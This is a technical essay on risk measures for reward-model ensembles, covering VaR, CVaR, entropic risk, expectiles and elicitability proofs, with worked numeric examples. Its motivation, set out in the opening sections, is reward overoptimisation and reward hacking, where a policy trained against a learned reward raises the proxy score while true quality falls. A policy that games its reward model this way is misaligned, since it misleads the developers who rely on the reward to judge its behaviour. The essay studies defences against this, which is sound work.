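# Scoring policies by tail risk over a small ensemble of reward models: elicitability, estimation error and selection

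## Reward-model ensembles and the risk measures applied to them

A reward model learns from human or AI judgements to give numerical scores to behaviour, usually a language model's responses to prompts. Developers use it in place of those judgements when they train another model. A reward-model ensemble is a set of several reward models for the same task. Its members tend to agree on ordinary responses and disagree on unusual ones. Developers can use this disagreement to evaluate a policy (the model under training, seen as a rule that turns prompts into responses) cautiously, by looking at the scores from the members that rate it lowest rather than at its average score. A risk measure is a formula that combines the members' scores into one such cautious number. Several risk measures come from finance, where they describe the bad end of a distribution of returns.

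### From comparisons to a reward, and from a reward to a policy

Most reward models learn from pairwise comparisons: an annotator reads a prompt x with two responses and marks the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, links such choices to scores. In the form that Yang, Stante and colleagues (2026), in *RewardUQ*, use, the probability that the annotator prefers response y to response y′ is

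P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)),

where r is the reward. Equal rewards make the choice a coin toss, a lead of one point gives the better response a 73% chance, and a lead of two points gives it 88%. Training looks for the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable, which is the same as minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) over pairs in which the annotator preferred y⁺ to y⁻. Only differences within a prompt enter this formula. A model can therefore add any constant to all its scores for one prompt without fitting the data any worse, a freedom that Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, had to remove before they could compare raw scores across models.

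Developers then optimise a policy against the learned reward. The simplest method is best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n responses and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Reinforcement learning instead changes the policy's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more likely. It usually carries a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from that of the starting model π₀. With a penalty of weight τ the optimal policy has a closed form, on which Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, build their analysis:

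π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/τ).

Modest errors in the reward do damage because the exponential amplifies them. If the reward model overrates one response by one point and τ is 0.5, the odds of that response against a correctly scored one are e² ≈ 7.4 times too high.

In overoptimisation, as Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, optimising a fixed reward model almost always raises that model's score, while quality as humans would judge it improves at first and then often begins to fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first systematic measurement of this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters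 on those labels. As they optimised against a proxy, the gold score rose and then declined. Under best-of-n sampling, the gold score follows d(a − b·d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and the constants a and b depend on the proxy. This curve peaks at d = a/(2b). They chose the form using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested its predictions at n up to 60,000.

Any noisy proxy would produce some of this shortfall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both the gold score and the noise are normally distributed. Selecting for high proxy scores then selects partly for noise, so the expected gain in gold score is the gain in proxy score times Var(gold)/(Var(gold) + Var(noise)), or half the proxy gain if the variances are equal. In this model, the expected gold score always rises with the proxy score, but more slowly. Gao and colleagues saw it fall,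 so they concluded that either the noise has a different distribution or another mechanism is involved.

More preference data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the exercise with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, raising the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000. The best gold reward they could reach grew in line with √log M, which increases by only about 40% over that 500-fold range. For the smallest proxy, a plain log M fitted almost equally well, so the slow growth is better established than its exact form. An ensemble needs no new labels, only several fine-tuned copies of a pretrained model, which Coste and colleagues consider relatively cheap.

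### Why models fitted to the same data disagree

An ensemble is useful only if its members differ. In *Towards Reliable Alignment*, Banerjee and Gopalan (2024) trained ten reward models with the same settings on the same preference data, about 50,000 pairs, and the ten gave widely differing scores to one correct answer about who created Superman. They attribute this to the small size of preference datasets compared with pretraining data, and to the randomness of a training procedure that stops after one or two passes. In the later version of the paper, *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) add that differences of opinion between people matter where raters give scores directly.

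Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five language models that differed only in the random seed and fine-tuned each one five times, again varying the seed, which gave 25 reward models for every task and model size. The 25 performed similarly on held-out data like the training data. For summaries of Reddit posts, at the largest size, their mean accuracy was 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet when two models from different pretraining runs were used to pick the best of 16 candidate summaries, they picked different ones more than half the time. Their rankings diverged further as reinforcement learning moved the policy away from its starting point. The reward is underspecified, meaning that the preference data determine it in the region they cover but constrain it only loosely elsewhere. Optimisation moves the policy outside the covered region.

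### Two readings of an ensemble

The value of policy π under member i, J_i(π), is the average reward that the member assigns to π over prompts and responses. Suppose five members give a policy the values 0, 4, 6, 7 and 8. What these values imply about the policy's true value depends on how we interpret the members.

On one reading, the members are draws from a posterior, a probability distribution over reward functions given the data. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021) take this approach in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*. Human demonstrations or preferences are compatible with many reward functions, so they use Bayesian inference to weight these by plausibility and then sample a finite set. The true reward function is then, as far as anyone can know, one more draw from the same distribution. If so, the policy's true value is equally likely to take any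 rank among the six values, and the chance that it lies below the lowest member's, here below 0, is 1/6. Adding members shows the distribution in finer detail, but only more evidence about the reward would narrow it. Any reward function in the low tail could be the true one, so a cautious person has good reason to ask about that tail.

On the other reading, the members are noisy measurements of a single fixed reward. Banerjee and colleagues assume that a learned reward equals the true reward plus Gaussian noise with mean zero, independent across responses. Monteiro Paes and colleagues treat members as independent approximations of one perfect reward and prove that, when a policy trains on the average of n of them, its reward approaches the ideal at rate n^(−1/2). Here the best summary of the five values is their mean, 5, with a standard error of about 1.4, and the member at 0 is mostly a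 bad measurement. If the noise is symmetric, all five members overshoot the truth with probability (1/2)^5, so the chance that the truth lies below 0 is 1 in 32, compared with 1 in 6 on the posterior reading. As the ensemble grows, the mean converges to the truth, while the minimum falls further below it. With Gaussian noise, the average of the lowest tenth stays about 1.75 standard deviations too low, however many members there are. A tail score is then a safety margin whose size depends on the noise, not an estimate of a particular bad case.

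Such a margin can still be useful, because a very noisy option is more likely than a steady one to look best by chance. Banerjee and colleagues simulate a choice among three options in which the worst one has the noisiest estimate. A policy that ignores the noise does worse than choosing uniformly at random in 39% of runs, while one that discounts noisy estimates does so in 0.15%. However, the noise levels are known in the simulation, whereas with a real ensemble they have to be estimated. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) combines the two approaches by treating each member as an independent estimate of the true reward and then optimising against the lowest. This is consistent if one reads the lowest estimate as a probable lower bound.

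Actual ensembles fit neither reading well. Coste and colleagues trained all five of their members on identical data and varied only the seed, which changes the starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the examples. The spread of such an ensemble reflects randomness in training and may miss much of the uncertainty that the data leave. I would place it nearer to the measurement reading, but its errors may not centre on zero, since the members can all err in the same direction. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, include a shared error component in their model of the scores. Some developers resample the data for each member. Yang and colleagues report in their survey that others approximate a posterior directly over part of a single model, which is closer in spirit to the first reading.

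### Risk measures on five members

Let J stand for the policy value when the reward function is uncertain, F for its distribution function, and α for the fraction of least favourable reward functions that a score looks at. Value-at-risk (VaR) is the α-quantile,

VaR_α(J) = min{z : F(z) ≥ α}.

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), also known as expected shortfall, is the average of J over the worst α fraction. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same convention for α, though there the tail runs over a policy's responses under one reward model and here it runs over reward functions. For a continuous distribution CVaR is simply the mean of J given that J is at or below VaR. Five members form a discrete distribution, and for that case Javed and colleagues use a formula due to Rockafellar and Uryasev, which in the present notation reads

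CVaR_α(J) = max over s of { s − (1/α) · E[max(0, s − J)] }.

(Their α is one minus the α used here, so 0.95 in their paper means the worst 5%.) The worst-member score is the lowest J_i. The mean-minus-variance score is the average of the J_i minus λ times their variance, where λ is a weight the developer chooses. Coste and colleagues introduced both scores to language-model training and applied them to single responses, but the arithmetic is the same for policy values.

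| Score | Calculation for the values 0, 4, 6, 7, 8 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| VaR, α = 0.4 | lowest value with at least 40% of members at or below it | 4 |
| CVaR, α = 0.4 | (0 + 4)/2 | 2 |
| Worst member | lowest value | 0 |
| Mean minus variance, λ = 0.25 | 5 − 0.25 × 8 | 3 |

The discrete case needs its own formula because the tail can include only part of a member's weight. At α = 0.3, VaR is still 4 and the mean of the values at or below 4 is still 2, but those two members hold 40% of the weight and the tail should hold only 30%. The formula counts all of the lowest member's 20% and half of the next member's, which gives a CVaR of 1.33. At α = 0.1, the tail is smaller than a single member's weight, so VaR, CVaR and the worst-member score all equal 0. With five equally weighted members, the three are equal for every α up to 0.2.

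If the worst member's value falls from 0 to −100, VaR at α = 0.4 stays at 4, while CVaR drops to −48. Javed and colleagues prefer CVaR partly because VaR doesn't measure how low the values beyond the quantile are, and partly because maximising VaR is NP-hard, whereas CVaR can be handled with convex optimisation. They also think the pure worst case tends to be too pessimistic, so their objective combines CVaR with the mean.

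Mean-minus-variance can fall when one member's reward rises. If the highest value rises from 8 to 18 and the others stay the same, the mean rises to 7 and the variance to 36, so the score falls from 3 to −2. The variance term penalizes upward disagreement as well as downward. This is useful if the high value is the one in error, the case Coste and colleagues had in mind, but it means that the score does not specifically measure the low tail. The score also depends on the units of reward. Doubling every reward doubles the other three scores but quadruples the variance, so a value of λ that suits one ensemble may not suit another.

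### Entropic risk and its special cases

A fifth measure connects several of these scores. The entropic risk of an uncertain reward r is

−β log E[exp(−r/β)],

where a small β means more caution. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive it from a game against an adversary. Let p be the believed distribution of the reward. The adversary may replace p with any distribution Q in order to make the expected reward low, but pays β times the KL divergence of Q from p. The adversary's best choice is to reweight p in proportion to exp(−r/β), which moves probability towards low rewards, and putting that choice back into the objective gives the formula above.

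The limits follow from the price. When β is very large, any departure from p costs too much, Q stays at p, and the score is the mean. As β goes to zero departures become free, all the weight moves to the lowest member, and the score becomes the worst-member score. For an ensemble of m members with a single lowest one, the entropic risk at small β is close to the lowest value plus β log m, the price of moving all the weight there, and this term vanishes with β. If p is Gaussian with mean μ and variance v, then E[exp(−r/β)] equals exp(−μ/β + v/(2β²)), and taking −β times the logarithm leaves

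μ − v/(2β).

This is mean-minus-variance with λ = 1/(2β). For other distributions it is only the beginning of a series, whose next term depends on skewness.

The five values 0, 4, 6, 7 and 8 illustrate how accurate the Gaussian form is for a non-Gaussian ensemble.

| β | Adversary's weight on the lowest member | Entropic risk | Mean minus variance, λ = 1/(2β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32% | 4.57 | 4.60 |
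| 2 | 81% | 2.80 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 98% | 1.59 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | over 99.9% | 0.80 | −3.00 |

When caution is mild, the two columns nearly agree, though the Gaussian form is slightly too high because it does not account for the long lower tail. At β = 0.5 it returns −3, which is below every member's value, so no reweighting of the five members could produce it. Hahami and colleagues show the same failure on a ten-member ensemble in which eight members like a response and two do not.

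Their result shows which assumptions lie behind each rule, but it doesn't settle how cautious to be. They set β equal to the KL weight τ of the policy optimisation, which fixes λ and leaves nothing to tune, but they do this for simplicity and acknowledge that the two coefficients play distinct roles and need not be equal. Uncertainty by itself is also not a reason to lower the score. When they start from a Bayesian treatment in which exp(r/β) is the likelihood that a response is optimal, they obtain β log E[exp(r/β)], which lies above the mean, so uncertainty raises the effective reward. The pessimism comes from adding an adversary, which is a choice about how to guard against reward hacking.

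VaR and CVaR lie outside this family, but CVaR also has an adversary, which can reweight the members without penalty as long as it multiplies no member's probability by more than 1/α. At α = 0.4 the limit is 2.5, so the adversary can raise the probability of each of the two lowest members from 20% to 50%, and the average is again 2. Hahami and colleagues themselves suggest CVaR as the more robust choice when rewards have heavy tails and the exponential average becomes unstable.

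Training a model to output a policy's CVaR, or comparing two forecasts of it, requires a loss function that only the correct value minimises on average. A quantity with such a loss is called elicitable. VaR is elicitable under mild conditions, but CVaR on its own is not. Ensembles in this literature are also small, with about three to ten members. Hahami and colleagues calculate that with five members, even the variance has a relative error of about 71%, assuming only ordinary sampling noise. This leaves open how far a tail estimate from so few reward models can be trusted, and how much less it can be trusted once a search has picked the policy with the highest estimate.

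## Why value-at-risk is elicitable and CVaR alone is not

A developer can train a model to output a policy's VaR or CVaR directly. The developer repeatedly draws a random reward function, computes the policy's value y under it, and compares y with the model's output x using a loss S(x, y), which statisticians call a scoring function. Training moves x to the value that minimizes the expected loss, so the choice of loss determines which feature of y's distribution the model learns.

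### Consistent scoring functions

Let Y be the policy's value under a randomly drawn reward function, and let T(F) be the quantity of interest (a mean, a quantile, a CVaR) when Y has distribution F. A scoring function is consistent for T if stating the correct value never costs more on average than stating another number:

E_F[S(T(F), Y)] ≤ E_F[S(x, Y)] for every x and every F in some class of distributions.

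*Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (Brehmer, 2017) notes that any constant scoring function is consistent, so consistency alone is of little use. The scoring function is strictly consistent if equality holds only at x = T(F). A quantity is elicitable, relative to the class, if it has a strictly consistent scoring function.

The mean μ is the standard example, with squared error as its loss. Expanding the square around μ gives

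E[(x − Y)²] = E[(Y − μ)²] + (x − μ)²,

because the cross term contains E[Y − μ], which is zero. The first part does not depend on x and the second is smallest at x = μ and nowhere else. This argument needs a finite variance, but Brehmer shows that a different loss, such as x² − 2xy, elicits the mean whenever the mean exists. That loss is squared error without the term y², which has no effect on the best x.

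A loss that suits one quantity can give misleading rankings of forecasts of another. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset price by three forecasters. A statistician knew the process and forecast the true mean for each day, an optimist always forecast 5, and a pessimist always forecast 0.05. Under squared error, the statistician had the lowest average loss at 5.07, compared with 22.73 for the optimist and 7.61 for the pessimist. Under absolute error, the pessimist did slightly better than the statistician, at 0.96 against 0.97. Absolute error elicits the median, which for this skewed distribution is less than half the mean, so the statistician scored worse despite forecasting the mean correctly.

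### The pinball loss and the quantile

The loss for VaR is a lopsided version of absolute error, known as the pinball loss:

S(x, y) = (1 − α)(x − y) if x ≥ y, and α(y − x) if x < y.

At α = 0.1, the penalty is 0.9 for overstating the outcome by one point and 0.1 for understating it by one point. The expected penalty is therefore smallest for a low forecast that the outcome falls below only about one time in ten.

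To see that the best number is exactly the α-quantile, raise x by a small amount ε. With probability F(x) the outcome is at or below x, and the loss grows by (1 − α)ε. With probability 1 − F(x) the outcome is higher, and the loss shrinks by αε. The expected change is

ε[(1 − α)F(x) − α(1 − F(x))] = ε[F(x) − α].

The expected loss therefore falls while F(x) is below α and rises once F(x) is above α. The loss is lowest where F crosses α, and that point is by definition the VaR.

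If F equals α over a whole interval, every number in that interval minimises the expected loss. The five values from the previous section, 0, 4, 6, 7 and 8, show this at α = 0.4. Exactly 40% of the members lie at or below any number from 4 up to but not including 6, and stating 4, 5 or 6 gives an expected loss of 1.2. At α = 0.3 there is no tie, because stating 4 gives an expected loss of 1.10 and any other number gives a higher one. With m equally weighted members, ties occur whenever αm is a whole number below m, so a developer can avoid them by choosing an α for which αm is not whole. Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting (2015), in *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk*, accordingly state that VaR is elicitable for outcomes with a unique α-quantile. Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, describe the alternative of defining the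 quantile as the whole interval and counting any number in it as correct.

CVaR also appears in this calculation, though in a different role. Rearranging the expected pinball loss gives

α·E[Y] − α{x − (1/α)·E[max(0, x − Y)]},

and the expression in curly brackets is the one whose maximum over x is CVaR. The lowest expected loss is therefore α(E[Y] − CVaR). For the five values at α = 0.4 this is 0.4 × (5 − 2) = 1.2, as above. VaR is the position of the lowest point on the loss curve, and CVaR measures how deep that point is. Minimising a loss over x yields a position, and it remains to show that no other loss has CVaR as its position.

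### Mixtures and the counterexample

The proof rests on what happens when one pools two distributions. Suppose that S is strictly consistent for T, and that F and G have the same value, T(F) = T(G) = t. Let M be a mixture that draws from F with probability 1 − p and from G with probability p. An expectation under M is the weighted average of the expectations under F and G, so for any x other than t

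E_M[S(x, Y)] = (1 − p)·E_F[S(x, Y)] + p·E_G[S(x, Y)]
 > (1 − p)·E_F[S(t, Y)] + p·E_G[S(t, Y)] = E_M[S(t, Y)].

Since t has the best expected score under both F and G, it also has the best expected score under their mixture M, so T(M) = t. An elicitable quantity therefore has convex level sets, meaning that if two distributions share a value of T, every mixture of them has that value too, so a quantity that changes under such mixing cannot be elicitable.

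CVaR does change, as an example with α = 0.5 shows. Suppose a policy's value depends on which of two sets of reward functions is the relevant one. The two sets might reflect two views of what the annotators were asked to reward. Every reward function in the first set gives the policy the value 0, and we call this distribution F. In the second set, a quarter of the reward functions give it −4 and three quarters give it +4, and we call this distribution G. The developer thinks the two sets are equally likely to be the relevant one.

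| Distribution of the policy's value | Its worst half | CVaR, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| F: always 0 | all at 0 | 0 |
| G: −4 (25%), +4 (75%) | half at −4, half at +4 | 0 |
| Equal mixture: −4 (12.5%), 0 (50%), +4 (37.5%) | a quarter at −4, three quarters at 0 | −1 |

Within G, values of +4 fill half of the tail and offset the values of −4. When the sets are pooled, the zeros from F replace the +4s in the tail because they are worse, and nothing offsets the −4s. A loss that elicited CVaR would score 0 as better than −1 for outcomes from F and for outcomes from G. It would then also score 0 as better for the pooled outcomes, even though their CVaR is −1. Therefore no function S, however complicated, can elicit CVaR.

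The argument uses α = 0.5 only for convenience. If the second set gives −4 with probability α/2 and +4 otherwise, its CVaR at level α is always 0, and the CVaR of the equal mixture is −1 for every α up to 2/3. Above 2/3, the mixture's CVaR rises towards 0 but reaches it only at α = 1, where CVaR is the mean. The argument also doesn't depend on the values being concentrated, since Gneiting's proof covers smooth distributions on bounded intervals too.

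Kent Osband stated the mixture condition in his 1985 doctoral thesis at Berkeley, and Lambert, Pennock and Shoham introduced the word "elicitable" in 2008. Weber gave an example in 2006 in which CVaR's level sets are not convex, and Gneiting (2011) proved that CVaR is not elicitable, as Ziegel notes in *Coherence and elicitability* (2013). This result applies only to CVaR on its own, since Fissler and Ziegel later proved that a single loss can elicit VaR and CVaR as a pair.

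### The other cautious scores

Variance fails the mixture test even more simply. A policy worth 0 under every reward function in one set and 4 under every reward function in another has variance 0 in each set, but variance 4 when the sets are pooled with equal weight. Brehmer calculates that the variance of a mixture with weights p and 1 − p is the weighted average of the two variances plus p(1 − p) times the squared difference between the means. The added term is zero only if the means are equal. Variance is elicitable relative to the class of distributions with mean zero, because there it equals the mean of Y².

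The mean-minus-variance score has the same problem. With λ = 0.25, a policy that is always worth 0 scores 0, and so does one worth 0 or 8 with equal probability, whose mean is 4 and variance 16. Their equal mixture has mean 2 and variance 12, so it scores −1 rather than 0. Entropic risk is elicitable because it is a one-to-one transformation of the mean of exp(−Y/β), and Osband showed that such a transformation preserves elicitability. A suitable loss is the squared difference between exp(−x/β) and exp(−y/β). The two scores agree for Gaussian rewards, but only entropic risk has a loss that works across distributions in general.

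Ziegel proved that the mean is the only elicitable spectral risk measure, where spectral risk measures are weighted averages of CVaR at different tail levels. The mean is CVaR at α = 1, so the combination of CVaR and mean that Javed and colleagues optimise is also a spectral risk measure and is not elicitable. Wang and Ziegel (2015) give a short proof of a related result by Kou and Peng about distortion risk measures, which weight outcomes by rank. For distributions on finitely many values, the only such measures that pass the mixture test are the mean, quantiles (including a fixed blend of the two ends when the quantile is an interval), and fixed blends of the lowest and highest value.

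The worst case, the lowest value with positive probability, belongs to the last group. Pooling two distributions with the same worst case leaves it unchanged, yet Ziegel shows that the worst case is not elicitable either. Take two values a < b. If the outcome is always b, a strictly consistent loss must have a lower expected value for b than for a. If the outcome is a with a small probability p > 0 and b otherwise, the worst case is a, so a must have the lower expected loss. But as p shrinks to zero, the expected losses approach those for an outcome that is always b, so a's expected loss there cannot be higher than b's, which contradicts the first requirement. Passing the mixture test is therefore necessary for elicitability but not sufficient.

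This last argument relies on bad cases of arbitrarily small probability, which a small ensemble does not contain. With five equally weighted members, VaR, CVaR and the worst case coincide at α = 0.1, so the pinball loss elicits all three relative to the class of distributions with five equal weights. That class does not contain every mixture of its distributions. However, a model trained this way learns the lowest of five particular values, not the CVaR of the wider population of reward functions they came from.

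### What VaR leaves out

VaR is elicitable, but it has two well-known faults, which Emmer, Kratz and Tasche (2015) describe in *What is the best risk measure in practice?* as the most important criticisms of it. VaR does not reflect how severe the outcomes beyond the quantile are, and it can rate a diversified position as riskier than its parts. Two policies and five equally likely reward functions are enough to show both faults. The blend in the last row uses a coin toss to assign each prompt to policy A or policy B, so its value under every reward function is the average of theirs.

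| Policy | Values under the five reward functions | VaR, α = 0.3 | CVaR, α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 10 | −3.3 |
| B | 10, −10, 10, 10, 10 | 10 | −3.3 |
| Half A, half B | 0, 0, 10, 10, 10 | 0 | 0 |

Policy A's bad value has a weight of 20%, which is less than α, so it does not affect VaR at this level. Repairing this value therefore does not raise VaR, and training that maximises VaR would make it worse by any amount if doing so slightly improved the other four.

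The blend has the same mean as A and B (6) and a better worst case (0 instead of −10), but its VaR is 10 points lower. This is because blending replaces one severe failure with two mild ones, whose combined weight, 40%, exceeds α. A developer who ranks by VaR would therefore reject the blend and keep A or B.

This can't happen with CVaR, which is the lowest average an adversary can reach by reweighting the reward functions, raising no weight by more than a factor of 1/α. Take the reweighting that is worst for the blend. Under it, the blend's value is the average of A's and B's values, and each of those is at least that policy's own CVaR. So the CVaR of an even blend is at least the average of the two CVaRs. In finance, the corresponding property for losses is called subadditivity. It is one of four conditions for a coherent risk measure; the others concern scaling, adding a constant, and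 risk not increasing when a position's losses shrink. CVaR meets all four, but VaR can fail subadditivity.

This blending combines two policies while the reward functions stay fixed, whereas the mixing in the counterexample pooled two sets of reward functions while the policy stayed fixed. CVaR behaves well when policies are combined, but it has no loss function because of how it behaves when sets of reward functions are pooled.

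VaR ignores how bad outcomes are beyond its threshold, and whether that is a fault also depends on what the ensemble members represent. Ziegel cites Cont, Deguest and Scandolo, who found that subadditivity conflicts with robust estimation. A spectral risk measure that rewards diversification is also sensitive to single extreme observations. Emmer and colleagues reply that in finance and insurance very large losses do happen and belong to the process under study, so an estimate should respond to them. That defence also applies if the members are posterior draws, but it is weaker if they are noisy measurements, because an extreme value may then come from one badly trained reward model. If a developer wants a single number that is both coherent and elicitable, Ziegel's theorem leaves only expectiles, which generalise the mean by weighting squared errors differently above and below the stated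 value.

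## What non-elicitability does and does not prevent for learned rewards

No loss function elicits CVaR alone, but a single loss can elicit VaR and CVaR together. Fissler and Ziegel proved this for distributions with a finite mean and a unique α-quantile. A model trained on such a loss outputs both numbers. Statisticians already knew that variance, which is also not elicitable alone, is elicitable jointly with the mean. That case is easy because the mean and variance are a one-to-one transformation of the averages of Y and Y². Frongillo and Kash had conjectured that joint elicitation generally required such a transformation, but VaR and CVaR are a counterexample.

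### A joint loss for VaR and CVaR

Let v be the stated VaR, e the stated CVaR, and y the policy's value under a randomly drawn reward function. Fissler and colleagues give a whole family of joint losses. With the simplest choice they suggest for its two free functions, the loss is

S(v, e, y) = pinball(v, y) + exp(e) · [e − 1 − v + max(0, v − y)/α].

The first term is the pinball loss for VaR and depends only on v. The second ties e to v. To see how, write

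C(v) = v − E[max(0, v − Y)]/α,

whose maximum over v is CVaR by the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula. The expected pinball loss equals α(E[Y] − C(v)), so the expected joint loss is

α(E[Y] − C(v)) + exp(e) · (e − 1 − C(v)).

For fixed v, the slope in e is exp(e) · (e − C(v)), which is negative below C(v) and positive above it, so the best e is C(v). Substituting e = C(v) gives α(E[Y] − C(v)) − exp(C(v)), which falls as C(v) rises. The best v therefore maximizes C(v). This v is the VaR, and the corresponding e is the CVaR.

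For the five values 0, 4, 6, 7 and 8 at α = 0.3, the correct pair is 4 and 1.33.

| Stated VaR | Stated CVaR | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.33 | −2.69 |
| 4 | 0.33 | −1.69 |
| 4 | 2.33 | 1.10 |
| 6 | 1.33 | 0.04 |

The counterexample against CVaR does not apply to the pair (VaR, CVaR). Its two distributions both have a CVaR of 0 at α = 0.5, but their VaRs are 0 and 4, so a joint loss can have a different minimizer for each. If two distributions share both VaR and CVaR, every mixture of them does too, because C(v) at a common v is an expectation, and its value for a mixture is the weighted average of its values for the two distributions.

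Fissler and Ziegel expect the pair of VaR and CVaR to lose its elicitability where the quantile is not unique. With this loss, though, only the VaR is no longer uniquely determined. At α = 0.4, C(v) equals 2 for every v from 4 to 6, so the loss still determines the CVaR exactly. The method extends to other scores by eliciting more numbers together. According to *Elicitation Complexity of Statistical Properties* (2015), a weighted average of CVaRs at k different tail levels is elicitable together with the k corresponding quantiles.

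### Rewards have no natural zero

The exponential loss works whatever the sign of CVaR. A popular alternative from finance does not. Patton, Ziegel and Chen (2017), in *Dynamic Semiparametric Models for Expected Shortfall (and Value-at-Risk)*, chose the two free functions so that changing the units of Y leaves differences between forecasts' losses unchanged. The result is

L(v, e, y) = −max(0, v − y)/(αe) + v/e + log(−e) − 1.

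The logarithm is defined only for negative e, and the derivation of the loss assumes that VaR and CVaR are both below zero. This assumption is harmless for daily returns at tail levels of 1% to 10%, but not for rewards, because under the Bradley–Terry model a developer can add any constant to all the scores for one prompt.

Subtracting a large constant from every reward makes every CVaR negative, but it also makes the loss much less sensitive to errors in e. When v is correct, a wrong e adds r − 1 − log r to the loss, where r is the true CVaR divided by the stated one. If the true CVaR is −2, stating −1 adds 0.31 and stating −3 adds 0.07. After subtracting 100 from every reward, the same two errors add about 0.00005 each. The reward model still fits the preference data exactly as well as before.

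The exponential loss has a milder form of this problem. Adding k to every reward multiplies the penalty for a CVaR error by exp(k), so a prompt whose CVaR is five points higher counts about 148 times as much in an average over prompts. A developer who compares tail forecasts across prompts therefore has to fix each prompt's additive constant first, for example by measuring rewards relative to the starting model's average on that prompt. Zero then means "as good as the starting model", and CVaR can be positive or negative, which rules out the loss with the logarithm.

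Acerbi and Székely proposed a joint loss for VaR and CVaR in 2014, and Fissler and Ziegel later confirmed that it works if CVaR exceeds W times VaR for some fixed number W. CVaR is never above VaR, so this condition requires W to be greater than 1 when VaR is negative and less than 1 when VaR is positive, and no W satisfies it when VaR is zero. A loss with a fixed W therefore cannot cover both policies with negative VaR and policies with positive VaR.

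A correct forecast has the lowest expected loss under every valid joint loss. The ranking of two wrong forecasts can change with the loss, because each loss weights errors differently along the reward scale. *A dynamic factor semiparametric model for VaR and expected shortfall* (2026) compares financial forecasts under several losses, including the one with the logarithm, and finds that how models based on extreme-value theory rank appears to depend on the loss. Real ensembles are surely wrong to some degree, so a ranking of them is more trustworthy if it stays the same when the loss changes.

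### Optimising CVaR without eliciting it

Training a policy to have a high CVaR doesn't require a loss that elicits CVaR, because CVaR is the maximum value of C(v), which occurs when v is the VaR. Similarly, the variance is the minimum expected squared error, which occurs at the mean. *The Scope of Multicalibration* (2023) calls such pairs Bayes pairs and observes that the second member (here CVaR or the variance) is always elicitable once the first (VaR or the mean) is known.

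To find the policy with the best CVaR, a developer maximises C(v) over v and the policy together. With v fixed, the policy should maximise an ordinary average, the mean of the members' values after capping each at v, because max(0, v − Y) equals v − min(Y, v). In the five-member example with v = 4, the capped values are 0, 4, 4, 4 and 4, so a gain under any of the upper four members adds nothing, while a gain under the lowest member counts in full. As the policy changes, v moves to the policy's new VaR. The objective of Javed and colleagues, which combines CVaR with the mean, has the same structure with one more average. *Risk Budgeting Portfolios* (2022) reports a proof that combinations of CVaR and the mean are the only coherent risk measures that arise as optimal values in this way.

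The capping slows learning. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) studies CVaR over the random returns of a single agent. The usual method samples a batch of trajectories and updates the policy using only the worst fraction α, so the policy learns nothing from successful trajectories. If all the returns in the tail are equal, the update is zero. Similarly, with five reward models at α = 0.4, the update would depend on only two of them. The paper's remedy relies on the elicitability of quantiles. CVaR is the average of VaR over all levels below α, so the paper adds a term that optimises those quantiles, which the policy can learn from every trajectory through the pinball loss.

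Emmer and colleagues describe a two-step way to estimate CVaR: estimate VaR, then take the mean of the outcomes beyond it. An error in the first step passes into the second. Suppose the values are standard normal and α = 0.1, so that VaR is −1.28 and CVaR is −1.75. If the estimated VaR is 0.2 too high, the mean of the outcomes below it is −1.59, which is too optimistic by 0.16. Putting the same wrong VaR into the Rockafellar–Uryasev expression gives −1.79, which is too cautious by 0.04. The expression has its maximum, equal to CVaR, at the true VaR and is flat there, so a small error in VaR lowers the result only slightly.

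### Expectiles and entropic risk

A developer who insists on one number with its own loss can use an expectile. The τ-expectile of Y is the x that minimises the expected value of

τ · max(0, Y − x)² + (1 − τ) · max(0, x − Y)².

At τ = 1/2 the expectile is the mean. With τ below 1/2, outcomes below the expectile x weigh more than those above it, and the expectile is cautious and coherent. For the five example values at τ = 0.1, the lowest has a weight of 0.9 and the others 0.1 each, which gives 2.5/1.3 = 1.92. If the lowest value drops to −100, the expectile drops to −67, so unlike VaR it reflects how bad the worst case is. But if instead the highest value goes from 8 to 18, the expectile rises from 1.92 to 2.69. An expectile has no fixed tail fraction, and a high value under a favourable reward function can partly offset a low value under an unfavourable one.

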